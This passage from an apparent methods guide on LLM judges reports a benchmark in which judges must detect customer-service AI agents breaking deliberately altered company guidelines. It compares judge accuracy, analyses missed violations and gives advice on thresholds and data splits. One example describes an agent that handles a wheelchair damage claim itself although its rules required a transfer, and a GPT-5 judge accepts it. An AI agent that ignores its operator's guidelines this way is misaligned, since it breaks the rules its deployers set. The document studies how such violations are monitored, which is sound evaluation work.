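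Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, fine-tuned a judge for customer service. Their benchmark has 318 simulated conversations in which an AI agent should follow a company's guidelines. The researchers created violations by secretly altering some of the guidelines given to the agent. The judge receives the original guidelines and must decide, for each agent turn, which guideline applies and whether the turn violates it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,400 airline examples, with reasoning written by GPT-5, which had access to the correct labels. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on compliant turns and the second is accuracy on violations.

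| Judge | Health care | Insurance | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.9 / 77.7 | 91.9 / 83.9 | 91.7 / 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3 / 90.4 | 85.7 / 88.9 | 78.2 / 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 / 26.0 | 48.6 / 32.0 | 44.4 / 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87.1 / 88.7 | 89.1 / 86.6 | 88.6 / 88.5 |

GPT-5 was 8 to 15 points less accurate on violations than on compliant turns. The fine-tuned model was nearly balanced and caught more violations than GPT-5 in all three domains, two of which were absent from its training data. These accuracies differ slightly from Acc0 and Acc1 because the judge must also name the right guideline on a compliant turn but only has to flag a violation. Acc0 is therefore at least as high as the reported accuracy on compliant turns, so GPT-5's gap may be larger than reported, and the fine-tuned model may also be more accurate on compliant turns than on violations.

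Yang and colleagues deliberately made the violations hard to detect by selecting altered guidelines whose effect another language model missed, so every judge is less accurate on them than on ordinary violations. A human expert checked 100 of that model's verdicts and found 16 wrong, so some of the supposed violations may be harmless. The training examples came from the same process, so the good results in health care and insurance don't show that the judge would detect violations by real agents.

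The researchers also sorted 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 70% of them, GPT-5 had compared the turn with the wrong guideline. In one of the other cases, the rules required the agent to transfer a customer who reported a damaged wheelchair to a human or a claims workflow. The agent handled the claim in the chat instead, and GPT-5 accepted this as a "claims workflow". A lower threshold would catch few violations like these, because the judge finds no violation of the rule it is checking.

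Using a model trained for a different purpose does not reliably help. Yang and colleagues also tested reward models, which learn from people's preferences between answers, and counted a negative reward as a flag. On the insurance conversations, one based on Llama 3.1 8B was right on 97% of compliant turns and 47% of violations, while InternLM2-1.8B-Reward was right on 22% of compliant turns and 91% of violations. Zero is an arbitrary threshold for both, but the Llama model separates the two kinds of turn better, with a d′ of 1.81 compared with 0.59 for InternLM, so only the Llama model would gain much from a new threshold.

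A fine-tuned model learns its annotators' standard along with their mistakes. A judge trained on the X-Value labels would learn any excess strictness in them. A judge trained on one fixed standard may ignore a new policy in the prompt, which is why CoPE's training set contained contradictory policies. The share of violations in the training data also influences the threshold. A model trained on 65% violations becomes more inclined to predict them, so the evaluator should reset the threshold after training to suit the share expected in use.

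### Data for tuning and data for testing

All four remedies involve choosing a version, and the choice makes that version look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, each with a true Acc1 of 50%, on 200 violations. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 55%. *GuardNet* likewise warns that tuning thresholds on the final test set leads to over-optimistic results.

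The evaluator should therefore divide the labelled data into three parts: one for training and writing prompts, one for setting the threshold and fitting calibration, and one for the final test. With X-Value, using 2,000 samples for the first part and 1,000 for the second would leave 1,750 for the test, including about 1,130 violations. That is enough to measure Acc1 to within 3 points. Both answers to a question should go in the same part, because otherwise a model could learn from one how to judge the other.

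The evaluator then runs the original and corrected judges once each on the test split and reports Acc0, Acc1 and d′ for both. If Acc1 has risen but d′ has not, the correction has only moved the threshold, which also increases false positives.
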